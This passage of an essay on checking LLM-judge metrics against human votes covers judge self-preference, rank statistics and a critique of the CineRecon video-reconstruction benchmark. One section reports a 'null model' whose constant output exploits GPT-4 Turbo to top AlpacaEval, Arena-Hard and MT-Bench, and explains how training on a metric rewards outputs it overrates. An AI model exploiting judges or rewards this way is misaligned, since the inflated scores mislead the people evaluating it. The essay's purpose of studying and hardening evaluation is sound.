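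The size of the effect is less certain. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify a confound in the usual tests and report that correcting for it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own family, and Haiku scored models from its family more harshly. A benchmark developer cannot infer a judge's bias from its name and has to measure it, using human comparisons that include models from the judge's family.

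The subject matters as well. In marketing, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found Spearman correlations between judges and people of typically 0.35 or less.

The most encouraging recent result comes from AutoEval, which Arena launched in July 2026 to score new models before enough people have voted on them. Arena trained a reward model directly on votes up to the end of April and tested it on models released later, where the ranking correlation exceeded 0.98. This is a better test than most because the metric was built before those models were released. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than ten points. Arena treats models within five points of each other as indistinguishable even with live votes.

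Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the human votes in Chatbot Arena could change which model came first. No metric can be expected to reproduce an order that depends on so few votes.

### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboard

All of these correlations, including AutoEval's, cover models whose developers were trying to make a good chat model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead submitted a "null model", which returns the same uninformative text whatever the prompt. They designed the text to exploit the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, without using the benchmarks' own prompts.

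| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

People would have given the null model a win rate of about zero. AlpacaEval gave it 76.9% before the length correction and an even higher rate after it, because the correction credits short answers and the null model's text was short. For ordinary models, the same correction had brought the results closer to the human ranking.

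These scores are from 2024, and a newer judge might not overrate the same text. But for the same reason as before, a high correlation would still not show whether a judge overrates such text.

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a model's quality and some cue that the judge likes, such as length. Across the models in a validation study, the standard deviation is 10 points for quality and 3 for the cue, and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation between quality and score is then 10/√(10² + 3²), or 0.96. If a developer raises an average model's cue by 30 points without improving its quality, the model's score rises to nearly three standard deviations above the mean, which would put it first on most leaderboards. The correlation depends on how much the cue varied among the models in the study, so it does not measure how far a developer could raise the cue.

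Even including the null model would have changed the correlation little. Suppose people and the judge rank 38 models identically, but people rank a 39th last and the judge ranks it first. Each of the 38 is then off by one rank and the 39th by 38, so Σd² = 1,482 and Spearman's coefficient is still 0.85. On many benchmarks, that would count as good agreement, even though the judge's top-ranked model gives an empty answer.

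The benchmarks' developers can reasonably argue that they meant the correlation to cover only ordinary submissions. Zheng, Pang and colleagues call their experiments mainly a proof of concept. Anyone who looked at the null model's output would disqualify it, and a researcher comparing a few models that nobody had tuned to the judge can ignore the problem. Human votes can also be manipulated.

But ordinary submissions change once a benchmark is public. Dubois and colleagues warn that a cue such as length may predict human preferences at first but stop doing so once developers optimise for the metric. Their leaderboard shows signs of this. The length correction hurt open models trained on preferences the most, including three in the top 15 that each fell eight places. Their developers need not have intended to cheat, because any training that rewards the judge's preferences will produce longer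 answers if the judge favours them. Reading the outputs would not identify these models, since a wordy answer looks like a normal one.

### Metrics as training rewards

The defence does not cover using a benchmark as a training reward. Training generates many outputs, scores each and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. It therefore favours outputs that the metric overrates, even if nobody set out to find them. Training also uses the scores of single outputs, so errors that would cancel out in a model's average still affect what the model learns.

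AVBench proposes using its scores as a reward in this way, but its human study covered four finished models, none of them trained on AVBench. A video model trained for high lip-synchronisation scores might learn to synchronise lips, or it might learn to make faces that SyncNet, the tool behind the score, can process easily. The published correlation would not show which had happened, because it comes from the four earlier models.

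Using one judge for both training and evaluation hides the problem further. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates this with BM25, an old search method. If the 20 results that BM25 returns are defined as the relevant ones, BM25 gets a perfect score whether or not its results are any good. Using a different judge from another company is only a partial remedy, because Gera and colleagues found that most judges share many biases.

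Training on automated rewards can still produce output that people prefer. In October 2026 Arena reported that training on a combination of human preferences and explicit criteria had moved the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live leaderboard, where people vote. The preferences came from five million votes on the same site, so the result may partly reflect the tastes of Arena's visitors, but people did see and prefer the new images.

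A developer who offers a metric as a reward could run the same kind of check before release by training a model on the metric, saving copies along the way, and asking people to compare each copy's outputs with the original model's. If the metric's scores keep rising after the human win ratio has levelled off or begun to fall, the model is learning to exploit the metric. The point where this starts shows roughly how much training the metric can withstand.

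## CineRecon: a twelve-model study with a balanced design

HumanScore compared thirteen models but paired them at random. *CineRecon*, released in October 2026, compared twelve and controlled how often each pair met.

The benchmark tests whether an agent, a language model that can operate software, can rebuild a video as an editable 3D scene. The agent watches an excerpt from a film, a game or a sports recording, writes code for the animation program Blender, and renders the scene as a new video. Filmmakers could adjust such a scene and use it to guide a video generator. Each agent rebuilds 50 videos at three levels of detail. Proxy allows simple blocks for people and objects, Simplified requires recognisable shapes, and Detailed requires the visible details of the original.

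The metric is GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that accepts images. For each of 360 short clips, it compares the original with the reconstruction at matching times and scores each item on a checklist 0, 0.5 or 1. One item requires a crouching person's hand to reach the ground and stay there. The items cover camera consistency (viewpoint, camera movement and cuts), static consistency (objects, appearance and positions) and dynamic consistency (movement and actions). A clip's score in each of these three dimensions is the average of its item scores in that dimension.

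### Who meets whom

The human study had 1,440 comparisons, 480 in each dimension. In each comparison, raters saw the original and two reconstructions at the same level of detail. They chose the reconstruction that matched the original better on the dimension being judged, or answered that there was no clear difference. They did not see the models' names or the metric's scores.

The twelve models form 66 pairs. Within each dimension, every pair was compared seven or eight times, and every model appeared in 79 to 81 comparisons. The developers ignored the models' scores when they chose the comparisons.

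Equal exposure matters because beating a weak model counts as much toward a win ratio as beating a strong one. Suppose models X and Y are equally good, and each beats a weak model W 90% of the time and loses to a strong model S 90% of the time.

| | Comparisons with W | Comparisons with S | Expected win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 20 | (54 + 2)/80 = 0.70 |
| Y | 20 | 60 | (18 + 6)/80 = 0.30 |
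| Either, with even exposure | 40 | 40 | (36 + 4)/80 = 0.50 |

Sports leagues have the same problem. *Functional Ratings in Sports* (2019) gives the example of Northern Colorado, a college team with 19 wins and 11 losses against a weak schedule.

Random pairing seldom produces an imbalance this large, but it adds chance error. For example, if a model wins 90% of the time against half of its opponents and 10% against the other half, its win ratio over 75 comparisons with random opponents has a standard error of 0.058. Fixing the number of comparisons with each opponent lowers this to 0.035, because only the individual results then vary by chance.

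A balanced design has the drawback of collecting as many votes on obvious pairs as on close ones. In *4DCodeBench*, Shen, Kovačič and colleagues (2026) instead favoured pairs whose next result would reduce the uncertainty most. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The agents in their study rebuild videos of physical events such as tearing bread, and 76 people made 3,587 judgements of 17 models.

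For unbalanced schedules, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* proposes a "round-robin winning percentage", the share of comparisons a model would be expected to win if it were compared with every other model equally often. This would give an unbalanced study win ratios that readers could interpret in the same way as CineRecon's.

### Three votes per comparison

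The same three raters independently judged all 1,440 comparisons, and each comparison's label was the answer that at least two of them chose. The developers excluded 19 comparisons because of reported problems, such as videos that failed to play, and another 61 because all three raters gave different answers, which left 1,360.

A majority label is less noisy than a single vote. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.08 higher on average with the majority.

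A majority label discards the margin, so a 2–1 vote counts as much as a 3–0 vote. If each rater independently prefers one model with probability 0.6 and nobody declares a tie, the majority prefers it with probability 0.65. Averaging the three votes would preserve the margin. A study that uses majority labels instead would need about 30% more comparisons to distinguish the two models equally well.

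Averaging would also remove the need to exclude the three-way splits. In these cases each model gets one vote and the third vote is for no difference, so the obvious label is a tie. Excluding them changes the win ratios little. An average model lost about ten comparisons across the three dimensions, and restoring them as ties to a model with 227 valid comparisons and a win ratio of 0.70 would lower the ratio to 0.69. The exclusion matters more for instance-level agreement, because any result from the metric on these 61 comparisons would differ from two of the three raters' votes.

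Only about 4% of the comparisons ended in a three-way split. Three people choosing at random among the three answers would split on 22%, but raters who declared a tie 3% of the time and otherwise tossed a coin would also split on about 4%. CineRecon reports neither the tie rate nor a measure of agreement between raters, so the low number of splits is weak evidence that they agreed well.

### From labels to win ratios

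CineRecon calculates the usual win ratio for each model in each setting and dimension. It then averages these ratios across the three settings with equal weight, and then across the three dimensions. It applies the same steps to the raters' labels and the metric's scores.

Suppose a model gets 15 points from 26 camera consistency comparisons under Proxy, 12.5 from 25 under Simplified and 9 from 24 under Detailed. The three ratios are 0.577, 0.500 and 0.375, and their average is 0.484. Pooling all 75 comparisons would give 0.487. The two results are close because the design is balanced. They would differ more if exclusions had removed many comparisons from one setting.

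With about 75 valid comparisons, a win ratio in one dimension has a standard error of at most √(0.25/75), or 0.058, if the comparisons are independent. The overall ratio uses about 227 comparisons, which lowers the maximum to 0.033. Ties, lopsided pairs and the balanced schedule reduce the error further.

### Strong correlations and a crowded middle

The intervals in the table come from Fisher's formula, and the last column follows from the published coefficients.

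| Dimension | Valid comparisons | Spearman | Pearson | Approximate 95% interval for Pearson | Spearman without the top two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 448 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Static | 456 | 0.965 | 0.951 | 0.83 to 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Dynamic | 456 | 0.832 | 0.904 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 1,360 | 0.951 | 0.975 | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.92 |

These intervals are far narrower than those for four-model studies, and all of them exclude a weak relationship.

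CineRecon's Spearman coefficients, unlike VBench's, are values the formula can produce. With twelve models and no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − Σd²/286, and the four coefficients correspond to Σd² of 28, 10, 48 and 14.

People and the metric both rank Claude Opus 5.5 first and GPT-6 Astra second in every dimension and overall. Those two models therefore add nothing to Σd², and the same sums can be used to calculate the coefficient for the other ten. For dynamic consistency, it is 1 − 6 × 48/(10 × 99), or 0.71. The approximate 95% interval, 0.06 to 0.94, is too wide to establish that the metric ranks these ten models well on movement and actions.

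The ten models are hard to rank because many of them are close together. On the leaderboard, Opus 5.5 scores 76.6 overall and Astra 63.8, while the next six models score between 45.2 and 52.4. For dynamic consistency, averaged over the three settings, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash are within about one point of each other. The human results can't reliably separate such models either, because two win ratios with standard errors of 0.058 must differ by about 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level. Some of the disagreement about the middle ranks may therefore come from the votes rather than the metric.

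Instance-level agreement would show more about the close pairs. CineRecon does not report it, although its developers have both verdicts for all 1,360 comparisons. Shen and colleagues report it for their metric, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The metric's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.980 with the human ratings, and it agreed with people on 89.3% of 916 single comparisons, almost as often as people agreed with each other (92.1%). But when two models were within 50 Elo points (at 50 points, the better model should win about 57% of the time), agreement was close to chance, and it reached 75% only at a gap of 132 points.

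### The ceiling set by noisy votes

Noise in the votes keeps even a perfect metric's correlation below 1, as the estimates for HumanScore showed. How far below depends on the reliability of the human win ratios, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between models:

reliability = 1 − (squared standard error / variance of the observed win ratios).

The highest correlation a metric can be expected to reach is the square root of this. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this ceiling for human ratings and applies it to a speech-quality metric. The metric's correlation with listeners was 0.873 overall, against a ceiling of 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392, but the ceiling for those clips was only 0.701, so unreliable ratings explain part of the drop.

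If the human win ratios in one of CineRecon's dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.20 across models, a standard error of 0.058 gives a reliability of 0.92 and a ceiling of 0.96. For the overall win ratios, the same standard deviation and a standard error of 0.033 give a ceiling of 0.99.

The developers could estimate the reliability directly by splitting the data in half. They would put 25 videos in each half, calculate every model's human win ratio in both, and correlate the two lists. Each half contains only half the votes, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts their correlation r into the reliability of the full study:

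reliability = 2r/(1 + r).

If the halves correlated at 0.85, the reliability would be 0.92 and the ceiling 0.96. Because the result varies with the split, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which predicts how safe streets look to people, averaged over 2,000 random splits. Its halves correlated at only 0.356, giving a reliability of 0.525 and a ceiling of 0.737. The metric's correlation was low, at 0.262, and dividing it by the ceiling raises it only to 0.355, so noisy ratings were not the main reason it was low.

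Some papers underestimate the highest correlation a noiseless model could reach. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), for example, uses the correlation between two full panels of raters, which is the reliability. A noiseless model could reach the square root of the reliability.

CineRecon's three raters judged the same clips, so splitting the data by rater and comparing win ratios would show how much the raters' opinions differ but not how much the results depend on the choice of clips. Splitting by video would show both. With only twelve models, either estimate would be rough, and Cumlin recommends at least 50 items.

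The camera correlation, 0.959, is about as high as the illustrative ceiling. The metric may be excellent, but the human and metric win ratios also share some chance variation because both come from the same comparisons. If a model's comparisons happen to include the clips it rebuilt best, both of its ratios rise. *Measured or Real?* (2026) notes that such shared errors inflate a correlation, and gives an example in which no correction for reliability can remove the bias.

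CineRecon's developers could avoid most of this shared luck by calculating the metric win ratios from all the clips. The judge has already scored them for every model, which allows up to 71,280 comparisons per dimension. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* recommends a similar change for summarisation, calculating metric scores on the full test set instead of only on the summaries that people judged. This narrowed the confidence intervals by 16% on average in one dataset and 51% in another. The human rankings remained unstable, though, with a Kendall coefficient of at most about 0.85 between two rankings based on different random draws of about 100 documents.

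### Resampling videos and models

Fisher's formula does not use the individual votes. Resampling both the systems and the documents does, and it gave Deutsch and colleagues their most accurate intervals for summarisation. The method needs a small change for pairwise choices, because a model drawn twice has no comparisons with itself. CineRecon could use this version:

1. Draw 50 videos with repeats, and count each video's comparisons as often as the video came up.
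2. Recalculate the human and metric win ratios of all twelve models.
3. Draw twelve models with repeats and correlate their two lists of win ratios.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the correlations as the interval.

The first step draws whole videos because comparisons that share a video are not independent. A confusing camera movement, for instance, may affect all nine or ten of a video's camera comparisons. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research ideas from language models and had six comparisons for each set of background papers, resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%.

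The third step shows how much the result depends on particular models. In about one resample out of nine, neither Opus 5.5 nor Astra appears, so the correlation is computed from only the other ten models. The interval for dynamic consistency would probably widen the most.

The procedure does not account for uncertainty from the choice of raters. All the labels come from the same three people, and resampling so few would give little information about how a different panel would vote.

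### Ties on two checks or forty-seven

The metric produces a tie when two clips have exactly equal scores. How often this happens depends on the number of checklist items, which differs greatly between dimensions. An average clip has about 47 static checks under Simplified and Detailed and 18 under Proxy, but fewer than seven camera checks and about two dynamic ones.

With 47 checks, exact ties should be rare. Moving one item from "partially satisfied" to "fully satisfied" changes the score by about one point out of 100, which can turn a tie into a win even though people would often see no difference. Such narrow wins can mean little. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild scientific figures as slides, the judge agreed with people's choices only 46.7% of the time when its scores differed by less than two points, even excluding comparisons that people called ties.

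With two checks, ties are common. Suppose each check scores 0 with probability 0.6, and 0.5 or 1 with probability 0.2 each, which gives an average close to the middle models' dynamic scores. Two equally good models would tie on 27% of clips if their results were independent. On the other clips, the winner often depends on a single item.

The Spearman coefficients rise with the number of checks, from dynamic (lowest) to static (highest), so more dynamic checks per clip might improve the dynamic metric. But actions may also be harder to judge from still frames, and the Pearson coefficients follow a different order, with camera slightly above static. The developers could test whether the number of checks matters without collecting new votes. They would score static consistency with two randomly chosen checks per clip and measure how far its correlation falls.

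### The judge as a contestant

GPT-5.6 Sol is both the judge and one of the twelve models. Its scores placed it eleventh, ahead of only Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any bias toward its own output did not put it first.

A low rank does not rule out a smaller bias. Even the low-ranked Qwen judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* favoured their own answers, and the average bias across all the judges was 1.22 positions. A bias of this size would barely affect CineRecon's correlation. If Sol's rank had otherwise matched the human one, wrongly swapping Sol with the model above it would lower Spearman's coefficient by only 0.007.

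The setup leaves less room for favouritism than judging prose does. Sol rates one reconstruction at a time against specific statements, and its instructions and evidence do not identify the model that made the reconstruction. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten language models judge selections of story constraints, which have no writing style to recognise. The models' preference for their own selections disappeared when they did not know who had made them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries, though its design could have missed a small effect.

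4DCodeBench provides a rough check for self-preference, because its overall score does not depend on a language model's judgments. Sol ranks above Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash on 4DCodeBench, but below all three in CineRecon, where Sol is the judge. The tasks differ, but strong self-preference would produce the opposite pattern.

GPT-6 Astra may have had a subtler advantage. OpenAI makes both Astra and Sol, and Astra wrote the first draft of every checklist, which people then reviewed and refined over several rounds. If the drafts focused on details that Astra readily detects in a video, its reconstructions would tend to include them. People also ranked Astra second in every dimension, so any such bias did not change its rank.

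The developers could subtract the human win ratio from the metric win ratio for each of the twelve models and see whether the differences for Sol and Astra are unusually large. They could also have another company's model judge the same comparisons, which would take at most 2,720 clip evaluations. They could then test whether the two judges' correlations really differ by using a permutation test, as Deutsch and colleagues recommend. The test puts both judges' scores on the same scale, swaps them at random for individual outputs, and counts how often the resulting difference between the correlations is at least as large as the observed one.
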